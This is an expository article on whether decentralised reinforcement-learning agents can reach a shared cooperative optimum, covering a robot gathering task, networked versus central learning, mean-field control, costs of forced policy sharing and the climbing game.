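# Whether decentralised agents that learn their own policies can reach a shared cooperative optimum

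## Learning with and without a central trainer

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes actions and adjusts them according to the rewards that follow, such as a robot, a traffic light, a trading program or a video game character. In cooperative problems, the agents have a common aim, such as covering an area or meeting at one place, and success is judged by the group's result. Engineers usually train cooperative agents on a central computer before sending them out. They can't do this when the agents are already in the field or no simulator of their surroundings exists, and they may choose not to if they don't want a whole fleet to depend on one machine. Each agent then has to learn its own rule of behaviour from its own experience, perhaps with some help from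 nearby agents, and it is no longer obvious that they will all arrive at the same rule or that the rule will be a good one.

### The gathering task

Benjamin (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control*, tests learning methods on a simulated task simple enough to carry all the basic terms. It has 250 agents, best pictured as robots, on a grid of eight by eight cells. At every step a robot moves one cell north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. The four corner cells are possible meeting points, and nothing in the task favours one corner over another. A robot at a corner receives a reward equal to the fraction of the population standing there with it. Anywhere else, or alone at a corner, it receives −1. (Benjamin then rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1. The raw numbers are easier to follow, and the rescaling does not change which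 behaviour comes out ahead.)

The *state* of a robot is the cell it stands on, and its *action* is one of the five moves. Its *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Here that is a table with 64 rows and five columns. The *return* is the sum of a robot's rewards over time, with later rewards counted for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Benjamin sets it at 0.9. A robot that stays forever at a corner with the whole population has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the population stays split evenly between two corners, every robot's return is 5. The mean of all the robots' returns is the *population-average return*, which a cooperative population tries to maximise.

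To improve its policy a robot needs an estimate of what each action is worth. The *Q-function* supplies it: Q(s, a) is the return a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the best-known learning rule, Q-learning, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out, the robot corrects its estimate after every step:

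Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a robot stands at the north-east corner with 60% of the population and currently estimates the return from staying at 4. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 4), or 4.02. With enough updates, the estimate approaches 6, the true return from staying beside 60% of the population for ever.

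Benjamin's robots use a similar rule, but with the action the robot takes next in place of the best one. In each learning cycle, a robot takes 500 steps with its policy fixed and stores what happened, then goes through the stored steps 100 times to improve its Q-function. It then updates its policy once, shifting probability in each cell towards the actions with higher Q-values, with a penalty on large changes. The cycle repeats a few hundred times. The robots aren't returned to their starting positions between cycles, because that would be impractical with a large fleet in the field.

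### Four ways to train the robots

Such a cycle can run on one machine or 250. Four arrangements appear repeatedly in the literature. They differ in what information each update uses, which machine computes it, and how much depends on that machine.

| Set-up | Information behind an update | Who computes it | If one machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training with decentralised execution | Joint information of all robots | A central trainer | Without the trainer, all learning ends; trained robots go on acting |
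| Central-agent learning | One robot's own samples | That robot, on behalf of everybody | Without the learner, nobody improves |
| Independent learning | Each robot's own samples | Each robot for itself | That robot keeps its old policy; the rest go on learning |
| Networked learning | Each robot's own samples and its neighbours' messages | Each robot for itself, followed by an exchange | That robot can take over a neighbour's policy |

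Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common of the four approaches in cooperative work. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody has defined it formally. The trainer may use any information that the agents will lack during execution, such as the true state of the environment, the other agents' policies and the group's joint action. One common method trains a "critic", a Q-function for the joint action, to evaluate each agent's policy as it learns. After training, the critic is discarded and each agent acts on its own observations alone. The agents may learn different policies.

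Training agents centrally involves less central control than having one computer choose every agent's moves during operation. With 250 robots and five possible moves each, that computer would have to choose among 5²⁵⁰ joint actions, a number with 175 digits. But central training still requires gathering all the information in one place. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that this may be infeasible in fully distributed systems or where privacy matters.

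Central-agent learning requires much less. One robot goes through the learning cycle, and a central node sends that robot's new policy to all the others without needing to observe what they do. "Mean-field" papers, which study very large populations, generally call this "centralised learning". Benjamin prefers "central-agent learning" because the older name suggests a trainer that sees everything.

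Benjamin compares central-agent, independent and networked learning, and so do Benjamin and Abate (2025) in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*. Neither work compares its networked agents with a trainer that learns from every agent's moves. When they report that a networked population learned faster than a "centralised" one, the centralised learner computes its update from the moves of a single agent. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, which have 500 agents, that learner also sees the true distribution of the population over the grid and learns from the population's average reward. But it has no record of what each of the other agents did, and every agent receives its update, good or bad. A trainer that learned from the joint actions of the whole group might be much harder to beat.

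Benjamin also objects to the central learner as a single point of failure, giving the example of a smart city whose road network stops when the one server that coordinates its vehicles crashes. That example applies to a server that the cars need while they drive. In central-agent learning as the algorithms define it, every robot already holds the last policy it received, so a crash stops learning but the robots keep acting as before. Learning still depends on the central agent, however. If each attempted policy update fails with a probability of one half, as in one of Benjamin's tests, a central-agent population makes no progress in half of its cycles. Among independent learners, about half the robots fail to update in each cycle and cannot get a new policy from the others. In a networked population, the successful robots can pass their new policies on, and the chance that all 250 fail in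 the same cycle is negligible.

Independent learners observe only their own cell and their own reward. This is a difficulty in cooperative problems, where the aim is to maximise the average reward of the whole population. In Benjamin and Abate's version of the problem, each networked robot estimates that average from its neighbours' messages, whereas an isolated robot must use its own reward instead. This substitution does little harm in the gathering task, because a corner that gives one robot a high reward gives the same reward to every other robot there.

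Networked robots learn as independent ones do, then exchange messages with whoever is in range. Benjamin and Abate use these messages in three ways. Robots pass on rewards, each labelled with its owner's identity so that nobody counts it twice, and use them to estimate the population's average reward. They share counts of how many robots occupy the cells they can observe. They also broadcast their policies, each with a score, so that a neighbour can adopt one that seems to do better than its own. A *communication round* is one exchange in which every robot broadcasts to its neighbours and updates on what it receives.

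Benjamin observes that the other two set-ups are special cases of networked learning. It becomes independent learning when there are no communication rounds, and central-agent learning when every robot always adopts the same robot's policy.

### The moving target

Q-learning has been proven to converge to the correct values for a single agent with finitely many states and actions and a suitably chosen learning rate, provided the environment does not change. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines this condition as requiring that the same action in the same state always bring the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each next state.

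Independent learners break this condition by learning at the same time. In the earlier example, staying is worth 6 to the robot at the north-east corner when 60% of the population is there. As the other robots update their policies, many head for the south-west and the share at the north-east drops to 20%. Staying is now worth 2, although the robot is on the same cell and has done nothing differently. Its earlier experience therefore leads it to overestimate the value of its corner. If it responds by leaving, it lowers the corner's value for the robots still there, and their estimates go out of date too. Researchers call this the *moving-target problem*, or non-stationarity, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that it distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning.

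The learning cycle described above only partly solves the problem. Every policy stays fixed for 500 steps, so what the robots are estimating does not change while they gather data, but then all 250 policies change at once. A central trainer can avoid more of the problem if all agents share one reward and it observes their joint action. It can then treat the group as one agent with a very long list of actions, and single-agent theory applies again. In central-agent learning, the surroundings still change after every update, but the change is far easier to anticipate because all the other robots switch to the policy that the learner has just adopted.

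How much the moving target harms learning is partly an empirical question. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithms for independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but often perform acceptably in practice. They describe communication with neighbours as the usual remedy when there is no central controller, because it makes proofs of convergence possible again. Du and colleagues mention an argument that the movement can also help, because in a growing population, pressure from other learners may push an agent out of a mediocre policy that it would never have left by itself.

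### The mean field

A robot could not track 249 others individually, because 250 robots can be arranged on 64 cells in 64²⁵⁰ ways, a number with 452 digits. According to Benjamin, methods that reason about joint states and actions have struggled to go beyond a few dozen agents. Mean-field theory, which comes from physics, simplifies the problem by replacing the other individual agents with the *mean field*, the distribution of the whole population over states. On the grid, this is a list of 64 fractions that add up to one.

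The shortcut works when the agents are interchangeable, meaning they have the same reward function and rules of movement, and their rewards depend on how many agents are in each place, not which ones. The gathering task meets both conditions. The theory also treats the population as infinite, so that one robot's move leaves the mean field unchanged. With 250 robots, a single move shifts 0.4% of the population from one cell to another, so this is an approximation. Benjamin and Abate cite results for cooperative problems in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so four times as many robots would halve it.

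Two problems share this machinery. In a *mean-field game*, each agent maximises its own return, and a solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In *mean-field control*, the agents maximise their common return, and the solution is the *social optimum*, the policy that gives the highest common return when every agent follows it.

The gathering task shows how far an equilibrium of the game can fall short of the best solution to the control problem. Suppose 60% of the robots have settled at the north-west corner and 40% at the north-east, seven moves away. A robot in the smaller group has a return of 4. If it set out alone for the larger group, it would incur a penalty of 1 on each of six cells along the way, and the better rewards at the end would be heavily discounted, so its return would be about −0.9. No robot in either group would gain by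 moving alone, so the split is an equilibrium. Its population-average return is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4, or 5.2, when 10 is available.

### Networks of neighbours

Whether networked robots can get out of such a split depends partly on which robots can communicate with each other. A communication network consists of agents and the links between pairs that can exchange messages directly. In Benjamin's simulations, two robots are linked whenever they are within broadcast range. The shortest range is a fifth of the grid's diagonal, roughly two cells, and the longest is the whole diagonal, which links every robot to every other. Links can also depend on factors other than distance. For example, agents far apart may connect by satellite, and a fixed agent may lose its links as its battery runs down.

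A network of agents is *connected* if a path of links runs between every pair. Its *diameter* is the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two agents. For example, if agent A is linked to B and B to C, the network is connected even though A and C have no direct link. Its diameter is two, the distance from A to C. Adding a link between A and C reduces the diameter to one.

When agents move, the links between them change. For example, A and B may be linked at first while C is alone, and later B and C may be linked while A is alone. Neither network is connected, but their combined links join A to C through B. A series of networks is *jointly connected* if its combined links join every agent to every other, directly or through other agents. Robots that roam over a large grid with weak radios may never form a connected network at any single moment, but their networks over an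 hour may be jointly connected.

### Agreement, optimality and speed

The prospects of agents without a central trainer depend on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agents reach *policy consensus*, meaning that they all hold the same policy, which two independent learners may never do.

The robots can agree on a policy that is not the best one for the group. If all 250 follow the policy "walk to the nearest corner and stay there", they agree perfectly, but from a scattered start they finish in four groups of about 62 and, once they have arrived, get a return of around 2.5 instead of 10. Robots that take different routes to the same corner hold different policies but can still collect the full reward.

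The last question is whether decentralised agents reach a good common policy faster or slower than they would with a central learner. Even agents that would get there eventually may need far more steps in the environment than are available.

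## The cooperative optimum and whether one shared policy can attain it

Agents that all hold the same policy may have agreed on a poor one, and judging how poor requires an exact definition of the best they could do. Benjamin and Abate give two definitions, one for a finite population in which each agent may have its own policy and one for an infinite population in which every agent follows the same policy. The best shared policy sometimes does as well as the best collection of separate policies and sometimes does far worse.

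### Return, welfare and equilibrium

Take N agents with the same states and actions. At step t, agent i is in state sₜⁱ and takes action aₜⁱ according to its policy πⁱ. Write μ̂ₜ for the actual distribution of the population over states at that step. The agent receives the reward R(sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ, μ̂ₜ) and moves to its next state with probabilities P(· | sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ, μ̂ₜ). R and P are the same for every agent, and other agents affect them only through the distribution. Agent i's expected return is

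Vⁱ(π¹, …, πᴺ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ, μ̂ₜ) ]

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It depends on all N policies because everybody's moves shape μ̂ₜ. The population-average return is

V_pop(π¹, …, πᴺ) = (V¹ + V² + … + Vᴺ) / N

and the finite cooperative problem is to find the N policies, not necessarily alike, that make it as large as possible.

In an infinite population that follows a single policy π, individual chance averages out and the distribution evolves by a fixed rule. Benjamin and Abate call the resulting sequence the *mean-field flow* that π induces:

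μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ)

with the sum over all states s and actions a. (They also allow policies that observe the mean field, which adds an argument to π.) The *social welfare* of π is the expected return of one agent in that flow,

W(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ]

and the social optimum is the policy π* for which W(π*) ≥ W(π) for every other π.

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′,

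Vⁱ(π¹, …, πⁱ, …, πᴺ) ≥ Vⁱ(π¹, …, π′, …, πᴺ).

In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so one common return replaces Vⁱ on both sides. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this version. The best possible set of policies is then always an equilibrium, because if one agent could raise the common return by changing its policy alone, the set would not be the best.

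An equilibrium need not be a cooperative optimum. In the gathering task, the 60–40 split between two corners remains an equilibrium even when every robot maximises the population's average. A robot that leaves the smaller group lowers the total reward by about 1.8 on each of the six cells along the way, because its own reward drops from 0.4 to −1 and the robots it leaves behind lose 0.4 between them. Its arrival raises the total only about 0.4 above the original level. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss of 7.6 outweighs the discounted gain of 1.9. For this reason Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, warn that theorems about equilibria may have little bearing on a team's global optimum. This does not settle which equilibria independent learners reach.

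### Two robots and two targets

A shared policy is also a list of N policies that happen to match, so the best shared policy can never beat the best list. It can fall well short. Suppose two identical robots must each choose between a west and an east target at the same moment, with nothing to tell them apart. They receive 1 if they cover both targets and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, one always goes west and the other always goes east, and they receive 1 every time. With a shared policy, each goes west with the same probability p, and they cover both targets with probability

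p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals ½. No shared policy covers both targets more than half the time.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve both groups and 1 if they serve only one, so they average 1.5 if each picks a group by tossing a fair coin. Neither taxi can improve on that alone, because both choices have the same expected payoff against a partner that tosses a coin. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that when the players share a common payoff and are interchangeable, any shared policy that no small shared change can improve is a Nash equilibrium.

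That is a weak guarantee, because it only protects the policy against one agent changing. If one taxi raises its probability of driving home to 0.6 and the other lowers its own to 0.4, the chance of serving both groups rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and it keeps rising as the two probabilities move further apart. Emmons and colleagues show that in a broad class of games, the best shared policies can be improved by such joint changes exactly when at least one agent chooses at random.

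The loss from sharing a policy can also be tiny. In another of their examples, ten robots receive a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. A shared policy can earn the larger reward at most 39% of the time. The best shared policy is for everyone to choose a, which earns only slightly less than the larger reward.

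### Telling the robots apart

Robots that follow the same policy can still behave differently if they observe different things. If the two targets are at the ends of an eight-cell corridor and each robot chooses an end based on its starting position, the best result one shared policy can achieve depends on where the robots start and what they can see.

| Starting cells | Each robot observes | Best chance of covering both ends |
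|---|---|---|
| Both robots on the same cell | Its own cell | 1/2 |
| Two independent random cells | Its own cell | 1/2 |
| Two random cells, never the same one | Its own cell | 4/7 |
| Two independent random cells | Both cells | 15/16 |
| Always opposite ends | Its own cell | 1 |

Random starting cells do not help if they are independent and each robot sees only its own, because the cell then works like a private coin. If the robots never start on the same cell, the rule "go to the nearer end" succeeds when they start in different halves of the corridor, and four of the seven cells left for the second robot are in the opposite half from the first. If each robot can see both cells, the rule "the robot further west goes west" fails only when they start on the same cell and the coins they toss to break the tie match.

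Robots that share a policy can also end up on different targets if they choose repeatedly. Suppose they choose a target at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, and each sees whether the other chose the same one. If each tosses a coin to choose its target at the start and after every clash, and otherwise keeps its target, the expected return is 9.1, compared with 10 for separate policies. If they cannot see each other's choices, no shared policy has an expected return above 5.

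Policy consensus therefore does not force agents to behave alike. This matters for *anti-coordination games*, in which return rises when agents behave differently from one another. Benjamin and Abate found in simulation that copying policies can help even in these games.

### The cost of forced sharing

Kuba and colleagues show how bad forced sharing can be. They take an even number of agents n, a single state and two actions, 0 and 1. The agents receive 1 if the first half of them choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round. Every other combination pays nothing. With separate policies, they receive 1 every time. If all of them choose 0 with the same probability θ, their expected reward is

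2 θⁿᐟ² (1 − θ)ⁿᐟ²

which is largest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. With two agents, this is the two-target problem and the result is ½. Ten agents get 1/512 and 250 agents get about 10⁻⁷⁵.

The loss is this severe because the reward depends on *which* agents choose 0, and identical agents cannot tell which half they belong to. If any even split paid 1, whoever was on each side, coin-tossing agents would succeed about 25% of the time in a group of ten and 5% of the time in a group of 250. That is still poor, but the success rate now falls only in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward also falls gradually, so that the agents lose only the amount by which the fraction choosing 0 differs from one half, 250 coin-tossers lose about 0.025 on average, and this loss shrinks as the group grows. In a large population, a shared policy therefore loses much less when the reward depends smoothly on the distribution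 of choices than when particular agents must play particular roles.

### When sharing loses nothing

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, look for problems in which a shared policy loses nothing even with few agents. They call such a problem a *homogeneous Markov game* and set three conditions:

- All agents have the same actions, and the state of the whole system consists of one local state per agent, from the same set of possibilities.
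- If agents trade local states and actions, they trade rewards too, and the probabilities of what happens next change only in which agent is which.
- Each agent observes the whole state from its own point of view without losing information, and agents that trade places trade observations.

Under these conditions, they argue, the best shared policy acting on these observations does as well as the best set of separate policies. If agents i and j trade places under the best set, j should now do what i did before, because the agents are interchangeable. Since j also observes what i observed, the same observation calls for the same action whichever agent makes it, and one shared policy is enough.

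One example is a simulated task in which N agents spread out to cover N landmarks on a plane. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. The conditions do not hold if half the agents are fast and half are slow, or if each agent controls a different part of one robot's body.

The game of Kuba and colleagues is also not homogeneous, because every agent observes the same raw state. Chen and colleagues restate the game with only one rewarded split but keep the value for two rewarded splits. The game becomes homogeneous if each agent's local state includes a unique number. The agents can then fill both roles with one shared policy, such as choosing 0 if their number is in the lower half and 1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained 10 and 50 agents on this version with a more gradual reward, and learning converged for both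 group sizes.

The argument has a gap when two agents are in identical local states. Swapping the agents then changes nothing, so the proof requires both to choose actions with the same probabilities, which may not be optimal. The original two-target problem, with both robots on the same spot, meets all three conditions as written, yet sharing a policy halves the reward. The result still holds where such ties never happen or do not matter. On a continuous plane with random starting points, exact ties have probability zero, but in the gathering task, 250 robots share 64 cells, so ties are unavoidable.

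Whether tying agents to one policy does harm depends on the reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams in which each of N agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. One function turns the efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any single agent puts in, and the team's reward is the average score. Agents that all divide their effort identically earn 1/M, while specialists earn 1, provided there is at least one agent per task. With four tasks, specialising gains 0.75. If the score is instead the smallest effort, so that everyone must contribute, specialising gains nothing.

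Their general criterion is how a task's score changes when the same total effort is concentrated in fewer agents. If the score rises, specialists do better, except where the best identical plan is for everybody to work on a single task. If spreading effort evenly never scores lower than spreading it unevenly, identical agents do just as well. Amir and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained teams on simulated tag, football and goal-capture tasks. The advantage of specialising disappeared as they gave the agents richer observations, just as the robots in the corridor do better when they can see each other.

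One shared policy can also attain the optimum in convex problems, provided the agents' observations are interchangeable. A cost is convex if the cost of an average of two choices is never higher than the average of their costs. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) starts with any list of policies and averages it over every way of assigning those policies to the agents. All agents then hold the same averaged policy, and by convexity its cost is no higher than that of the original list. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2019) extends the result to problems with many steps. The two-target problem is not convex, because the average of "go west" and "go east" sends both robots to the middle, where there is no target.

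### Why the finite problem is hard

Finding the best list of separate policies may be impossible in practice, even for two agents. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that act for a limited number of steps and each see only part of the state. (The date is that of an online copy. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) cites the result from 2002.) NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Learning does not cause this difficulty, which exists even when one planner with complete knowledge of the problem computes the policies in advance.

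Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment shows each agent one position on an enormous floor, and each must name a tile for its position without knowing what the other saw. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal tiling. They can be sure of avoiding this penalty only if both follow the same plan for a complete legal tiling, so finding the best policies means solving the puzzle.

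The number of policies grows quickly because an agent's best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. If an agent makes five decisions, with two possible actions each time and two possible observations between decisions, it has 31 possible observation histories. That gives 2³¹ policies for each agent and more than 10¹⁸ pairs. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes easier, dropping to NP-complete, if the agents' movements and observations do not affect each other and their combined observations reveal the whole state. The robots in the gathering task move independently, but NP-complete problems are still hard in the worst case.

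Learning by trial and error can also require many samples. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) considers a central controller that learns a Q-function for all agents jointly. The number of samples needed for its learning guarantee grows with the number of joint state-action combinations, which is exponential in the number of agents, N.

### What a large population changes

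Mean-field control replaces this problem with the search for one policy in an infinite population. This is a good substitute only if one shared policy is nearly as good as separate ones when there are many agents. Many papers on mean-field control assume this, but Sanjari and colleagues prove it for a broad class of problems in which the agents are interchangeable. They show that the infinite population has an optimal solution in which every agent follows the same policy, observes only its own state and the mean field, and randomises independently. Even a planner who sees every agent's state and history cannot do better. The same policy is nearly optimal for a large finite team.

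For a small team, the proof shows only that some optimal plan treats the agents interchangeably. Agents that follow the same policy independently may still be unable to carry out that plan. In the two-target problem, such a plan could use a single coin flip to decide which robot goes west and which goes east. This favours neither robot and always sends them in opposite directions, which the robots cannot guarantee if each flips its own coin.

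This kind of arrangement becomes harder to achieve as the group grows. If N agents are interchangeable, the correlation between any two agents' choices cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1). This limit is −1, or perfect opposition, for two agents, but −0.004 for 250, so two agents' choices in the larger group can hardly oppose each other. Sanjari and colleagues make the argument rigorous with a de Finetti-type theorem, under which infinitely many interchangeable agents act as if independently, given a quantity common to them all, which here is the mean field.

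Gu and colleagues calculate the error that comes from replacing N agents with infinitely many. In their finite problem all agents already follow one policy, so their result does not cover the loss from sharing. They prove that for every policy π in the class they consider,

| V_pop(π, …, π) − W(π) | ≤ C / √N

where C does not depend on N. As a result, the social optimum is within order 1/√N of the best shared policy for the finite population.

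The square root comes from ordinary sampling error, as *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If each robot independently goes east with probability ½, the fraction that does so typically misses one half by about 3.2 percentage points with 250 robots and by 1.6 with 1,000. The finite population adds a fresh error of this order at every step, and errors from earlier steps may grow. Gu and colleagues therefore assume that:

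- there are finitely many states and actions, and rewards are bounded;
- rewards, movement probabilities and policies change smoothly with the population's distribution, with no sudden jumps;
- γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1, where L_P limits how strongly the distribution affects movement and L_Π limits how strongly it affects the policy.

An existing error can grow by a factor of at most (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) in one step. Discounting also multiplies the error's weight by γ at each step, so the last condition keeps the discounted total finite.

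In the gathering task, other robots do not affect how a robot moves, so L_P is 0. If the policy also ignores the distribution, L_Π is 0 and the product with γ is 0.9, which satisfies the condition. A policy that reacts to the crowd must keep L_Π below 1/9, so even if the entire population jumped from one corner to another, a robot could shift at most 11 percentage points of probability between its actions. The reward also breaks the smoothness condition at one point, because a robot alone at a corner gets −1 rather than a small positive fraction. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that violates them may still have a small error.

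The error bound depends on the constant C as much as on the square root of the number of agents. Putting the gathering task's numbers into the formula for C, and leaving out the jump in reward for a lone robot, gives a bound of about 430 for 250 robots, although the return cannot exceed 10. The bound falls below 1 only with about 46 million robots. It describes how the error shrinks as the population grows, but it is too loose to establish that 250 or 500 agents are enough.

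The mean-field problem can also be hard to solve. Gu and colleagues' learner chooses a complete rule for the population at each step, and in the gathering task this rule has 256 free probabilities. In the worst case, the number of rules the learner must try grows exponentially with the number of free probabilities, though not with N. In experiments on a simulated network congestion problem, however, their mean-field algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods when there were more than 50 agents.

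## What agents reach when they learn without communicating

Even a planner who knows everything about a problem may be unable to compute the best policies for a team, and independent learners know far less. In some problems they still find the best *joint policy* (a list of one policy per agent). In others they settle on a worse equilibrium, even though they all share the same goal. A game with just two agents and nine outcomes can show how this happens.

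### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, describe a game in which agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same moment. Both then receive the same reward:

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

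They play many rounds without seeing each other's choices. Each agent uses Q-learning, which here needs only one estimate Q(a) per action because there are no states to tell apart:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

At first the agents choose almost at random, so each agent's estimate for an action is its average reward over whatever the partner happened to do. These averages follow from the table of rewards. Over time, the agents increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

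| Who is learning, and what the partner does | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, while B chooses at random | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | 3 |
| B, while A chooses at random | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| B, once A nearly always plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A, once B nearly always plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Both agents initially favour action 3 because it is the only one that never brings a large loss, so they begin to settle on a reward of 5. B still experiments occasionally and finds that action 2 yields 6 now that A predictably chooses action 3. After B switches, A finds by experimenting that action 2 yields 7, and switches too. Claus and Boutilier saw this sequence in simulations lasting 2,500 rounds.

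The agents then stay at 7. A would get 6 or −30 by changing its action alone, and B would get 0 or −30, so their pair of actions is an equilibrium. If B plays only actions 1 and 2, action 1 is A's best choice only when B plays it more than about 77% of the time. If each agent tries action 1 in 5% of rounds and plays action 2 in the rest, they try action 1 together in about one round out of 400 and receive 11. But B is nearly always on action 2 when A tries action 1, so A's estimate for action 1 approaches 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × (−30), or about −28.

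In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents receive 10 if both play action 1 or both play action 3, and 2 if both play action 2. If one plays 1 and the other plays 3, they receive a penalty k, and every other pair of actions gives 0. Against a partner that chooses at random, action 1 earns (10 + k)/3 on average and action 2 earns 2/3, so action 2, which is never penalised, looks better whenever k is below −8. In simulations with penalties between 0 and −100, the agents reached a reward of 10 less often as the penalty grew.

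Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe both actions and estimate the value of each pair of actions separately. In a game that pays 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, these agents coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners over 50 rounds, averaged over 100 trials. They knew the value of each pair, but they still judged an action by weighting those values by how often the partner had made each choice, which gives nearly the same average that an independent learner estimates. In the penalty game, they did better when they gave extra weight to the best reward an action could bring, and with that rule they reached a reward of 10 every time.

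### Guarantees of an equilibrium

The climb from 5 to 6 to 7 follows a general pattern. One agent at a time improves its return, and because all agents share the same return, the group's return rises too. With finitely many policies, this process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. But real learners do not take turns, and theorems about independent learning differ mainly in how they handle agents that all change at once.

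Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, let every agent change at every update. They consider problems that have a *potential function* Φ. Whenever one agent changes its own policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's return:

Φ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Φ(π′, π⁻ⁱ) = Vⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Vⁱ(π′, π⁻ⁱ)

Here π⁻ⁱ stands for the policies of all agents except i. If all agents receive the same reward, their common return is itself a potential function. Each agent follows the *policy gradient*, adjusting its own action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its return fastest. A change in one agent's policy changes that agent's return and Φ by the same amount, so the separate steps together make the same uphill step on Φ that a central computer would calculate. Leonardos and colleagues also show that any joint policy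 at which this climb levels off is a Nash equilibrium.

The agents come within ε of an equilibrium, meaning that none can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If they have to estimate the gradients from experience, the bound rises to 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller takes up to a million times as many updates, instead of a hundred times as many. They must also keep trying every action with some small probability, or their estimates could become wildly inaccurate.

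The proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach. That depends on their starting policies. In the climbing game, agents that begin by choosing uniformly at random and follow the exact gradient take the familiar route to a payoff of 7. If both instead begin by playing action 1 at least 80% of the time, they reach a payoff of 11.

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) divide time into long phases. Agents keep their policies fixed within each phase, apart from occasional experiments, so that each agent can learn accurate Q-values against fixed partners. At the end of a phase, an agent whose policy is already close to its best reply keeps it. Any other agent switches to a near-best reply with probability 1 − λ and otherwise keeps its current policy. Arslan and Yüksel call this reluctance to change inertia, and it keeps agents from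 getting stuck switching at the same time. Suppose A plays 1 and B plays 2 in the climbing game, for a reward of −30. A's best reply is to play 2 and B's is to play 1. If both switch, they get −30 again, and they could go on swapping forever. With inertia, eventually only one of them switches.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that agents using this method converge to an equilibrium in every *weakly acyclic* game, provided the phases are long enough and every agent observes the state of the whole system. In such a game, a sequence of best replies, made by one agent at a time, leads from any joint policy to an equilibrium. Every fully cooperative problem with finitely many states and actions is weakly acyclic.

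In the climbing game, the outcome now depends on the starting pair and on which agent happens to switch first. If the phases are long enough for exact best replies, λ is ½, and all nine starting pairs are equally likely, then the agents end at 11 one third of the time and at 7 the rest of the time. Their average reward is 8.3, more than the ordinary Q-learners get but well below 11.

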